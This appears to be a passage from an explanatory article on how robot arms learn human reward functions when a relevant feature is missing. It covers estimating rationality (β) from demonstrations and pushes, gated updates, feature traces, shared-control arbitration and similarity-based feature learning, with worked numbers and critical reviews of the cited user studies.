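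They again reply that more input and more varied input would help, and here too variety matters more. If the woman repeats her demonstration in the same room, the absurd explanation that she wants the cup near the laptop only gains support. If someone first moves the laptop so that a path avoiding her body also stays far from the laptop, the robot has to give up that explanation. Bobu acknowledges that how much data would be enough is an open question. She also suggests starting with a simple hypothesis space and switching to a more expressive one only when β is low for every weighting. The robot can then detect the problem with the simple space before the expressive one hides it by fitting the demonstrations.

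### Other reasons for a low β

A low β under every weighting can also occur when the feature list is complete and the person demonstrates carefully. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a failure of the Boltzmann model. That model includes assumptions about which options the person was choosing from and what they expected each to lead to, and either assumption can be wrong.

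*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it concludes that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

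Something similar can happen with the cup. Suppose a man cares only about the laptop but doesn't realise that the arm can manage the wide path or the compromise. Of the two paths he considers, the one clear of the body is further from the laptop, so he demonstrates that one. The woman demonstrated the same path, so the robot arrives at the same beliefs, with β lowest for every weighting, even though this time it isn't missing a feature. If it left the two paths he never considered out of its calculation, the laptop-only weighting with β = 10 would explain his choice almost perfectly.

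Freedman and her co-authors kept β fixed and, in small simulated worlds with a goal and patches of lava, varied which paths a simulated person could demonstrate and which paths the robot believed were available. They measured the damage to the learned reward as *regret*, the reward that the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch they tried, but one kind had a mean regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. In those cases, only the robot considered the best path, and the person also had options that the robot left out. The person's choice could then be the worst path on the robot's list, and the robot would learn the opposite of what the person wanted. When only the robot considered the best path but its list included all the person's options, the mean regret was 0.23.

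They therefore suggest erring on the side of a long list of options. If someone picks a path that isn't on the list, the robot can at least detect immediately that the list is wrong. However, an engineer who follows this advice when detecting missing features should expect more false alarms. Robots that assumed too many options tended to be less certain about the reward than they should have been, and, as in the example of the man with the laptop, they could also infer too low a β.

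People can also be mistaken about how the world responds to an action. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such beliefs affect the feedback people give. Their 211 participants, nearly all affiliated with Arizona State University, planned routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a grassy or an icy landscape, and then to a text saying either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. The participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along an edge. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. They never saw the elf move, so they couldn't correct their beliefs by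 watching it.

Everyone had the same goal, but their feedback varied with their beliefs about slipping. In the grassy landscape, the reassuring text shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) towards the routes that are best on stable ground, counting only the part of the effect mediated by the slipping ratings. In the icy landscape the shift was 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55), and the average over both was 0.46. Shaheen and his co-authors found no evidence that the effect depended on the kind of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections, for example, would probably not remove it.

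The text also affected feedback in ways that the slipping ratings didn't capture. Some participants may have done what they thought the text was asking for, although it described the ground and gave no instructions about routes. The experiment randomised the text but not the beliefs, so the 0.46 depends on the statistical model that separates their effects. The texts were also blunter than most real misunderstandings, and the study measured feedback without training a reward on it. The study still shows that people who want the same thing can give systematically different feedback because they expect different consequences. A robot that is wrong about what they expect will attribute the difference to noise or to preferences.

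A second man who cares only about the laptop, and who knows about all four paths, could also demonstrate the one clear of the body if he believes that the arm shakes at full stretch and would swing back towards the laptop on the wide path and the compromise. Asking for another demonstration would not help the robot distinguish him from the woman or the first man, since all three would show it the same path again, whereas someone who had handled the arm clumsily would probably show a different one. Asking for a reason could help. The first man would say that the arm can't reach any further and the second that it shakes, while the woman would mention her body, and only her answer would indicate that the robot needs a new feature.

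## Learning less from corrections the robot cannot explain

The robot has to respond to a push while the arm is still moving, so it has no time to test every combination of weights and β on a grid, the method Bobu and colleagues used with demonstrations. The ordinary update avoids this search by learning from every push in full, even those about something the robot can't measure.

### How levelling the cup changes the wrong weight

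The ordinary update adds α times the change in the feature sums to the old weights. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derive it by looking for weights that make the bent path score as far above the planned path as possible without straying far from the old weights. If Δ is the change in the feature sums, the robot maximises

w · Δ − |w − old w|² ÷ (2α)

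Setting the derivative to zero gives w = old w + αΔ. The derivation assumes that the person prefers the bent path and that the listed features are the reason.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, with a weight of −0.5, and α is 0.1. It is carrying the cup at a tilt, so the person turns the robot's hand to bring the cup upright. It is hard to turn the hand of a seven-joint arm without also moving it, and this push happens to raise the height sum by 2. The weight becomes −0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.3. The robot now penalizes height less, so it may plan a higher path, but it still carries the cup at a tilt. If the person's next attempt lowers the hand, the weight moves back toward −0.5. Bobu and colleagues show an example in which the person only tries to keep the cup upright, but the weight on table distance keeps changing and the arm's path oscillates.

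This is *unintended learning*, in which the robot changes its estimate of something the person didn't mean to correct. It can happen even with a complete list of features, since people often change several at once by accident. For that case, Losey and colleagues propose assuming that each push is meant to correct a single feature. The robot works out which feature the person most likely meant to change and updates only that feature's weight. If the cup's angle were on the list, the robot could attribute a levelling push to the angle and leave the weight on height unchanged. When the angle is missing, the robot still has to pick a listed feature, and here it would pick height.

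### Measuring wasted effort

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) gave the robot a way to judge whether a push concerns any of its features, and they extended the work in their 2020 paper. They assume that people don't push harder than they have to. If a much smaller push would have changed the robot's features in the same way, the person was probably trying to change something else. In one example, a woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body, and its hand also ends up slightly closer to the table. The ordinary update teaches the robot to keep the cup low, but someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed down, with less effort.

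The robot first bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as in the ordinary method, and computes the feature sums of the bent path. It then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same sums. The wasted effort is |u|² − |u*|², where u is the actual push, written as a list of joint torques, u* is the smallest equivalent push, and |u|² is the sum of the squared torques in u.

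The wasted effort gives an estimate of β without any knowledge of the weights. Pushes that lead to the same feature sums have the same reward whatever the weights are, so the reward cancels out of the Boltzmann formula and only the effort remains. After an approximation of the formula's denominator, the log probability of the actual push is, apart from a constant,

(k ÷ 2) × log β − βλ × (|u|² − |u*|²)

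Here k is the number of torques in a push, 7 for this arm, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. The expression is largest at

β̂ = k ÷ (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

The hat on β̂ means it is an estimate. If k = 7, λ = 1 and |u|² = 10, a push whose smallest equivalent has |u*|² = 9 gives β̂ = 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5. If |u*|² is only 2, β̂ is 7 ÷ 16, or about 0.44.

If a feature changes in proportion to the push, the smallest equivalent push is the part of the original in the direction that changes the feature fastest, and the rest is wasted effort. The two pushes just described are 18° and 63° away from that direction. β̂ depends on the amount of wasted effort, not on the proportion, so it also depends on how strong the push is.

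| Actual push, squared | Smallest equivalent, squared | Angle between them | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18° | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 63° | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 45° | 3.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 18° | 0.35 |

A weak push at 45° gets the same β̂ as a firmer one at 18°, and a very hard push at 18° gets a lower β̂ than the one at 63°. Someone who pushes the arm hard in roughly the right direction may therefore teach the robot less than someone who pushes it gently in a less accurate direction.

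The estimate also depends on how many features the robot has to match. In the proportional case, a push in a random direction has on average one seventh of its squared size along a single feature's direction. With seven independent features, no other push on a seven-joint arm would produce the same sums, so every push looks perfectly explained, with no waste. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate β̂ for each feature, but a deliberate push on two features then looks wasteful for each of them. If the two features' directions are at right angles and the push is halfway between them, with |u|² = 10, then |u*|² is 5 for each feature and β̂ is 0.7.

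The search for u* can also fail. The actual push already gives the right feature sums, so a solver that starts there may stop immediately. The robot would then find no wasted effort and learn fully from the push. Bobu and colleagues got reasonable results by starting the search from a push of zero.

### From β̂ to a smaller update

A value such as 0.44 means little on its own, because it depends on λ and on how hard people usually push, so the robot needs examples for comparison. Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew whether each push concerned a given feature. They computed β̂ for every push and fitted two curves, one for well-explained pushes and one for poorly explained ones. (The curves are chi-squared distributions, which cover only positive values and have a long right tail.) The robot starts by assuming that a new push is equally likely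 to be of either kind, then compares the heights of the two curves at the push's β̂. If a β̂ of 0.44 is four times as common among poorly explained pushes as among well-explained ones, a push with that value has a 20% probability of being well explained. The value of λ doesn't matter as long as it is the same for the examples and for new pushes.

The gated update is the ordinary one with a multiplier between 0 and 1:

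new weights = old weights + α × m × (feature sums of the bent path − feature sums of the planned path)

m = p × F₁ ÷ (p × F₁ + (1 − p) × F₀)

Here p is the probability that the robot derived from β̂. F₁ measures how well the change in the feature sums fits a well-explained push, and F₀ measures how well it fits a poorly explained one. F₁ is the exponential of the reward that the bent path gains over the planned one under the new weights. F₀ is a bell curve centred on no change, since a push about something other than the listed features should leave their sums roughly the same. Because the new weights also appear in F₁, the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

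The robot makes the ordinary update when p is 1, because m is then also 1, and ignores the push when p is 0. When F₁ and F₀ are equal, m equals p, so if p is 20%, the levelling push moves the weight on height from −0.5 to −0.46. The ordinary update would move it to −0.3.

However, F₁ and F₀ can be far from equal. A bell curve falls off very quickly, at a rate set by a constant, ν (nu), so the robot may treat a large change in a listed feature as strong evidence that the person intended it, however inefficient the push was. With ν = 1 and p still at 20%, a levelling push that raises the height sum by 0.5 gets a multiplier of about 31%. One that raises it by 2 gets about 93%, so the robot makes nearly all of the mistaken update. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that if ν is far too high or far too low, the robot learns from everything. They recommend using the labelled pushes to find a value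 at which poorly explained pushes barely change the weights, but they had no way of doing this automatically.

### Testing the estimate and the update

The labelled pushes came from a study in which twelve people each pushed a JACO arm as it carried a cup. The researchers asked them to change the hand's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the cup's orientation. The arm followed a fixed path and did not learn from the pushes. Afterwards, the researchers computed the β̂ that the robot would have inferred with different subsets of the features, so the same push could be well explained with one subset and poorly explained with another.

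On average, β̂ was higher for well-explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Poorly explained pushes had values close to zero, while well-explained ones varied widely because some people were better than others at making the correction. The test compares averages, so it doesn't show how often the robot would misjudge a single push, and a clumsy correction of a listed feature could easily look like one the robot can't explain. The study also found that poorly explained pushes changed the listed features considerably. This confirms that the ordinary update would learn the wrong things from such pushes, but it also casts doubt on the assumption behind F₀ that they leave those features nearly unchanged.

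The second study tested the updates while the arm was learning. Twelve people who had never worked with the robot used both the ordinary and the gated update on four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot lacked the relevant feature in one of the two tasks. Participants watched the faulty path and then the path they should teach, practised once, and completed two recorded rounds. When the feature was missing, the researchers also asked them to correct any other unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour.

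The researchers measured regret as the difference in feature values between the desired path and the robot's actual path. They also added up how far the weights moved during learning, since weights that swing back and forth move farther in total.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature listed |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the gated update (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
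| Distance covered by the weights | Shorter with the gated update (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The results for missing features are good evidence that the gated update reduces unintended learning. Bobu and colleagues' conclusion that it does no harm when the feature is listed is plausible, particularly for regret, but a non-significant difference among twelve people does not show that the two methods perform equally well.

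In the survey, participants rated the gated robot significantly better on a scale for unintended learning (p = 0.0046), a scale that included whether they had to undo their own corrections. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the robot did the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). One would expect these results from a method that only makes the robot learn less.

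### What the gated update leaves undone

If a robot ignores a person's push to level a cup, it goes on holding the cup at a tilt after the person lets go, and the person has to level it again on each later trip. Bobu and colleagues describe their method as a first step. They say that, ideally, the robot would also identify the missing feature, but warn that a single push contains too little information for that.

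Like the inference from demonstrations, the gated update can fail to detect a missing feature. If the woman sits so that the arm passes just in front of her face, the easiest way to move the cup away from her may be to push it straight down. That is also the most efficient way to bring it closer to the table, so β̂ is high and the robot learns to keep the cup low.

Calibration is another weakness. Each feature needs its own pair of curves, and the curve for poorly explained pushes comes from features that the researchers knew about and hid from the robot. In a home, nobody will have anticipated the missing feature, and people may push differently when correcting for it. The second study couldn't test this because it used the same kind of arm and corrections to table distance and cup angle, which were both among the labelled pushes. The researchers also kept the objects and the person in the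 same places, and they acknowledge testing only simple motion tasks with a few features.

The method also relies on people economising on effort. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several common assumptions about corrections by having 60 people each supervise a robot arm as it tried to put 64 shapes into holes of the matching colour. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of the trials. People who put in more physical effort made more precise corrections, which supports the usual assumption that people trade precision against effort. However, the link was weaker for the less competent arm when it exaggerated its movements to reveal its goal than when it took the direct route (p = 0.0075). The study didn't test whether wasted effort indicates a missing feature.

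Two of their other results concern errors that β̂ can't detect. People more often withheld necessary corrections from the less competent arm (p < 0.0001) and more often gave unnecessary ones to the more competent arm (p = 0.0171). The researchers had predicted the reverse in both cases. β̂ can't detect a withheld correction because there is no push to evaluate, and it can miss an unnecessary one because the push can still be perfectly efficient, so the gated robot learns from it in full.

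### Later methods that act on confidence

In shared control, a person steers the arm continuously and the robot adds its own commands, so misplaced confidence interferes with the person immediately. Zurek and colleagues estimate β for each goal or skill the robot knows with a formula much like the one for pushes:

β̂ = t × k ÷ (2 × excess cost)

Here t is the number of steps so far and k is the number of values in each command. The excess cost is how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal, assuming the rest of the motion is ideal. The person's share of control is 1 ÷ β̂, capped at 1. At β̂ = 4 the robot supplies 75% of the command, and at 1 or below it supplies nothing. This method needs no labelled pushes, but the cutoff at 1 makes sense only if the costs are on a suitable scale.

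Zurek and colleagues show why basing the robot's share of control on the probability of the most likely goal fails when the real goal is missing. They steered a simulated arm towards a goal that wasn't in its set, and the probability it assigned to one of its known goals quickly rose to nearly 1, because the probabilities of the known goals have to add up to 1. A robot using this rule would have taken control away from the person entirely. β̂ stayed low for every known goal, so the person would have kept full control if the robot's share had been based on β̂ instead.

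In the user study, the method reduced both effort (p = 0.0005) and errors (p = 0.005) on unknown tasks, compared with a robot that took more control the closer it got to its predicted goal. However, the eleven participants rated the method poorly for understanding and usefulness until it had learned the new task. Very erratic steering towards a known goal can also look like a new task to the method.

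More recent systems limit the robot's share of control in other ways. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) gives the robot more control as its confidence in the person's goal rises, but never more than 80%, so the person can still resist when the robot is confident but wrong. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) also measures the robot's confidence in its own movements. One model infers what the person wants from images and language, and another generates the movements. The robot samples several possible movements, and its confidence falls when they disagree. With both kinds of confidence, 92% of tasks succeeded, compared with 83% when people steered without help and 44% when the robot used only its confidence in the person's intent. A robot's help can therefore make things worse even when it has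 correctly inferred what someone wants, if it can't carry out the task reliably.

Other work looks for evidence across many corrections. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) starts with a bounded set of possible parameters and narrows it using the direction of each correction. If the parameters the person wants lie outside the initial set, the set of remaining candidates shrinks towards the initial set's edge, so the robot can stop and report a problem when its estimate ends up very close to that edge. This avoids judging a single push by its efficiency, but the guarantee applies when the initial set is too small, not when no parameter represents the missing feature.

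In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) also use the moment when people step in. They turned 876 corrections from 120 people into pairwise comparisons. Some rank the corrected motion above the one the robot had planned. Others rank earlier moments above later ones as the robot approaches the point where the person intervened. The first kind was especially good for inferring the person's goal, the second for predicting when people would intervene, and a combination did well at both. The method assumes only that a correction is better than the plan, not that it is the best possible motion, so it requires less of the person than β̂ does. It still has to express that preference in terms of what the robot measures. If the robot doesn't measure the cup's angle, a push to level the cup that also lifts the hand becomes a comparison in favour of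 a higher path.

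## Teaching the missing feature with feature traces

If a robot ignores a push that levels a tilted cup, it keeps the right weight on height, but it still can't measure the cup's angle. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the robot stop and ask the person to teach it the missing feature. They designed a new kind of input for this, the *feature trace*, in which the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, trying to make it decrease throughout the motion. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

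### From a push to a new feature

The robot computes β̂ from the effort that the push wasted. If β̂ is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. Otherwise it pauses and asks for traces, ten in most of the experiments. It uses the traces to train a small neural network that takes the raw state, such as the positions of the joints and objects, and returns the value of the new feature as a single number. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero, so its plan doesn't change yet. Then it updates the weights using the push it couldn't explain, and replans.

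The robot needs the original push because traces don't show whether the person likes the feature. Someone who wants the cup near the laptop, to keep the rest of the table clear, could give the same traces as someone who is afraid of a spill.

In the earlier example, with α at 0.1, a levelling push that raised the height sum by 2 moved the weight on height from −0.5 to −0.3. Suppose the robot has now learned a tilt feature from traces, and the same push lowers the tilt sum by 3. The weight on tilt becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the robot plans to hold the cup more upright. The weight on height stays at −0.5 because the method changes only the weight of the feature that the push changed most.

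This rule depends on the units used to measure each feature. If the robot measured height in a unit ten times smaller, the height sum would have changed by 20, and the robot would have adjusted the wrong weight. In their 2022 extension of the method, Bobu and colleagues rescale the learned features so that their weights are comparable.

### Turning traces into training data

The robot could instead ask the person for the feature's value in each state, but it would need many values, and people can't reliably give precise numbers. With traces, they only have to get the order right. In a trace of 20 states, each state should have a higher value than every later one, which gives 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 ordered pairs, or 1,900 from ten traces.

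Ordered pairs don't determine how values in one trace compare with values in another. The network could order every pair correctly while one trace ran from 1 to 0.5 and another from 0.4 to 0. The method therefore assumes that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. Any two starts, or any two ends, then form a *tie*, a pair of states that should have equal values. Ten traces give 90 ties, 45 between starts and 45 between ends.

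Writing φ(s) for the network's output in state s, the model gives the probability that s has more of the feature than another state s′ as

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) ÷ (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It has the same form as the Boltzmann model for a pairwise comparison with β = 1, but with feature values in place of rewards. Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss, which the 2022 paper writes as two sums:

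loss = − [sum over ordered pairs of log P(earlier above later)] − λ × [sum over ties of log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

The constant λ sets how much the ties count. The contribution of a single pair depends on the gap between its two values.

| Value of the first state minus value of the second | Loss from an ordered pair | Loss from a tie, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.63 |
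| 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.63 |

The loss from an ordered pair keeps falling as the first value rises above the second, while the loss from a tie is lowest when the two values are equal. If a person's hand slips and briefly reverses a trace, some pairs will be misleading, but the other pairs can outweigh them. Ordered pairs far outnumber ties, so Bobu and her co-authors include every tie five times and set λ to 10.

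Some features don't allow a steady path from the highest value to the lowest, so the person can also label the ends of a trace. If she says that a trace starts at 50% of the feature's range, the robot adds half the range to the start's value before comparing it with other starts. A start with a value of 0.5 then counts as equal to a start with a value of 1.

Even a perfect trace doesn't show how much the feature changes from one state to the next, which matters because a linear reward adds up feature values. Suppose a trace has four states and the true feature falls evenly through the values 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The values 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 have the same order, but their ordered pairs give a slightly lower total loss (2.66 against 2.76). If the network could choose each value freely, training would favour this sudden drop over the correct, even decline. But a small network has to fit many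 traces with one fairly smooth function, which presumably prevents much of this distortion. The experiments tested the network's values as well as their order, so they would have revealed a serious problem.

### Six features on a real arm

An expert, meaning someone who knew how the algorithm worked, taught six features on a JACO arm.

| Feature | Where traces start | Where traces end |
|---|---|---|
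| Height above the table | High above the table | At the table |
| Angle of the cup | Cup upside down | Cup upright |
| Closeness to the laptop | Directly above the laptop | 30 cm away horizontally |
| Closeness to a laptop that later moves | The same, with the laptop in various places | The same |
| Closeness to a person | Directly in front of the person | Further away in front than at the sides |
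| Two objects and the space between them | Above an object or on the line between the two | Usually 20 cm away |

The researchers collected 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for each of the two harder ones (the laptop that moves and the pair of objects). They trained networks on random subsets of these traces, ten times for each subset size. Then they compared each network's output with the true feature in 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. They divided the mean squared error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means that the trained network did no better than an untrained one.

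Networks trained on the most data had far lower errors than untrained networks (F(1,113) = 372, p < 0.0001). Errors generally fell as the number of traces rose (F(8,526) = 21.1, p < 0.0001), and the results also depended less on which traces the network received (p = 0.0072). Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The network learned roughly where the two objects were but missed the finer structure.

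### Teaching by people who don't know the algorithm

Twelve people who did not know the algorithm then taught the table, laptop and person features. Because of the COVID pandemic, they used a simulator and dragged the arm with a mouse. Before the test, they read a manual, watched a video and practised for ten minutes on another feature. They then saw what the robot had learned and heard how they could have taught it better. For each of the three test features they gave ten traces, with no feedback until the end.

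The features participants taught had much lower errors than untrained ones (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from those the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964). Bobu and colleagues rightly don't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that beginners teach as well as experts. All twelve participants also had a technical background, and eleven were men.

The participants who did better than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). A robot might therefore get useful information by asking people how well they think the teaching went. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found them hard to draw with a mouse, so a real robot arm might have given better results.

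### The alternative of learning everything from demonstrations

Before this work, a robot that couldn't explain a person's input could have asked for whole demonstrations and used *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network calculates the reward directly from the raw state, so nobody has to name any features. The robot plans paths under the network's current reward. Training then raises the reward along the person's demonstrations and lowers it along the robot's paths. These steps repeat until the robot's paths resemble the demonstrations.

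The network has to learn both what matters and how much it matters from the same data. Good demonstrations also avoid the states the person dislikes. If nobody carries the cup over the laptop, the network has no example of what to avoid, whereas every laptop trace starts with the cup there.

Bobu and her co-authors compared the two methods in three tasks. In each, the robot knew two features, one of which was irrelevant, and lacked a third. The third feature was closeness to the laptop, height above the table or closeness to a person, and it mattered as much as the relevant known one. The deep network also received the two known features. Ten demonstrations contained about 610 states and ten traces about 390, so the deep network had more data. (The 2022 paper gives a lower average length for the traces, 31 states instead of 39.)

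At every amount of data, the reward learned with traces was closer to the true reward than the deep network's was across the 10,000 test states (F(1,595) = 336, p < 0.0001). Its error fell steadily as traces were added, while more demonstrations did not consistently improve the deep network. The trace method also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of starting points and goals (p = 0.0001). Its reward was still more accurate when the features came from the twelve people in the simulator and the deep network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001), though an expert still supplied the pushes that set the weights.

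The comparison gave traces an advantage because the true reward was a weighted sum of features, a form the trace method assumes but the deep network has to learn. The results still support using traces when a person cares about a few separable things and can teach each one.

### Starting with an empty list

In the 2022 extension, the person teaches every feature with traces, one at a time, without needing a push to start the process. The person then gives a few demonstrations, from which the robot learns the weights. Bobu and colleagues tested this with rewards that depended on one, two or three features. They used up to ten traces per feature and one, two or three demonstrations, while the deep network got up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. For three features, this comes to roughly 1,100 states with traces and 1,900 without.

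With expert teaching, the features again led to more accurate rewards overall (F(1,535) = 149, p < 0.0001). When only height above the table mattered, however, the deep network also learned a good reward once it had enough demonstrations. The quality of the planned paths did not differ significantly across all three tasks. The difference was significant only when the researchers excluded the easy task, which they decided to do after seeing the first result.

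The advantage disappeared when the features came from the beginners in the simulator. A single imperfect feature had still helped when the robot knew the others, but several together gave no significant improvement over deep inverse reinforcement learning. The comparison favored the deep network, which again had expert demonstrations from the real arm. Still, the result suggests that traces are better suited to filling a gap in a good list of features than to building a whole list from beginners' input.

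### What the teacher has to know and do

Bobu and her co-authors think it is fair to assume that people know what is missing, because the robot asks them for traces only after they have corrected it. In the user study, though, the researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a three-dimensional picture of its values, so nobody had to work out why a robot's behaviour bothered them and turn that into a feature. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test whether people can do this.

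The robot may also ask for traces at the wrong time. After a clumsy push to correct height, the person may have to teach a feature already on the robot's list or find something else to teach. But the robot never asks the woman who protects her face by pushing the cup straight down, because her push looks efficient.

Some features are hard to show as a steady decrease. A person might want the robot to move in a way that feels comfortable without knowing where comfort is high or low. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues that language is a better way to specify features than demonstrations, because a feature's meaning is often easier to put into words. A strict limit, such as a line the cup must not cross, is also awkward to show because the feature is constant on each side of the line and changes all at once when the cup crosses it. Traces also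 can't teach the robot about speed if each state contains only positions, because the same state can occur in a fast movement and a slow one.

The person also has to move the arm to states where the feature is strong, often the ones a correction was meant to prevent. To teach the cup's angle, the expert started with the cup upside down, so a real cup would have to be empty. To teach closeness to a person, the expert put the robot's hand directly in front of the person. This is harmless in a simulator, but someone at home may not want to do it with a real arm.

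Traces should also start in different places and go in different directions, since repeating the same trace adds nothing. The researchers suggest training several networks on the traces collected so far and asking for new traces from states where the networks disagree, but they did not test this.

People also have to be consistent about where they start and stop. Suppose someone stops one trace 20 cm from the laptop and another at 40 cm, without labelling either. Because the two ends are tied, the robot learns that closeness to the laptop is at its minimum at both distances. If the person wants 40 cm of clearance, the robot may learn to stop too close.

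### Correlations in the raw state

Moving a robot's hand also moves its wrist, elbow and upper arm, so a trace meant to show the hand's distance from the laptop could equally show the elbow's height. The network can learn the elbow's height instead and still order every pair correctly. This is the same problem that made the laptop weight reflect the woman's concern for her body, except that here it affects the feature itself.

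A network is more likely to rely on accidental correlations when it receives a full description of the arm. The researchers considered a raw state of 97 numbers: 7 joint angles, 21 joint coordinates, 6 object coordinates and 63 numbers for the orientations of the joints. In theory, the joint angles and object positions are enough, since the rest can be calculated from them. A network did better when it received the calculated positions and orientations directly, but with all 97 numbers it often relied on accidental correlations.

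The researchers cut the state to 36 numbers, 27 for the positions of the joints and objects and 9 for the hand's orientation. Even then, the network learned the person feature and the feature for a moving laptop significantly worse than when it received only positions. The results on six features therefore come from networks that received only positions or only orientations. For the two objects, even the 27 positions were too many, and the network learned the finer structure once it received only the nine coordinates of the hand and the objects.

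A robot with a missing feature doesn't know which inputs are relevant to it. The researchers tried having the robot choose them automatically. Using half of the traces, the robot trains one network on positions and another on orientations. It keeps whichever kind of input better predicts the order in the other half, then trains again on all the traces. This picked the right kind in about 85% of experiments. It fixed the two features that had suffered most, but the results varied more because a wrong choice made learning worse than making no choice. The robot could also ask the person whether the feature concerns position or orientation, which would often be easier for the person to answer than for the robot to infer.

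### Asking people which behaviours are alike

Feature traces require a person to divide what they care about into separate features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can't always do this. Its method has the robot show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. If two paths look different but both stay low and far from the laptop, a person who cares about those things should pick those two.

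A network converts each trajectory into a short list of numbers. If a person picks A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + m, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the squared distances from C to A and from C to B both exceed the squared distance between A and B by at least m. The robot then learns each person's reward from pairwise comparisons, starting from these lists of numbers.

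In simulation, the researchers used four true features to generate answers to between 100 and 1,000 questions. With 1,000 answers, the learned numbers predicted the true features better than those from networks trained without human input or on people's preferences. In the simulated arm task, 100 answers were too few to improve on an untrained network. An untrained network was often better than one trained on preferences, because the preference-trained network had learned accidental correlations from its data.

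Ten people, most with a technical background, then answered 100 questions each about a simulated arm with a table and a laptop. The network trained on their pooled answers was twice as good as an untrained one at predicting the two true features (p < 0.0001). It also helped the robot learn individual rewards (p = 0.0246), including those of a person whose similarity answers it had not been trained on (p = 0.0427).

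A thousand answers for two features is far more than ten traces for each, although answers are easy to collect from many people. Some participants found it hard to choose when one pair was similar in height and another in distance from the laptop. Viewing a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen also misled some of them. The learned numbers also have no names, so people can't check their weights as they can with a list of features, and there is no obvious way to add only the missing feature.

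### Learning from what people choose to look at

Similarity questions and traces both require people to do extra work before the robot becomes useful. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, tried to get the same information from what people already do when they customise a robot. Twenty-five participants designed signals for a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects, such as a sound to show that it was searching. They could browse up to a hundred options at a time and try out any that interested them.

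The researchers treated the options a person tried as similar to each other, the options the person ignored as similar to each other, and the two groups as different. They trained a network on these groups with a loss like the one for similarity questions. In a second study with 42 other people, the resulting features captured preferences more completely, needed fewer interactions and dimensions, and were more suitable for explanation than features learned from the robot's behaviour alone.

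This avoids a separate teaching task, but the data are less direct. Someone may ignore an option because they never scrolled down to it. The method also needs a large collection of behaviours that are safe to try, which is easier to provide for sounds and head movements than for an arm carrying hot coffee.

### Asking which features mattered

A comparison carries more information if the person also explains it. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask a person which of two options they prefer overall, which they prefer on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The researchers assume that any feature the person doesn't mention is irrelevant to that comparison.

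The system uses this assumption to create more data. Suppose path A has a laptop distance of 3 and a height of 2, while path B has a laptop distance of 1 and a height of 5. The person picks A and mentions only the laptop. The system swaps the heights and adds a second comparison, in which a path with a laptop distance of 3 and a height of 5 beats one with a laptop distance of 1 and a height of 2. A reward that favored A for its lower height would get the new comparison wrong.

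Peng and her co-authors tested this on imaginary mushrooms with six features, of which one, three or all six mattered. With simulated answers, their method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task with real descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into a list of relevant features.

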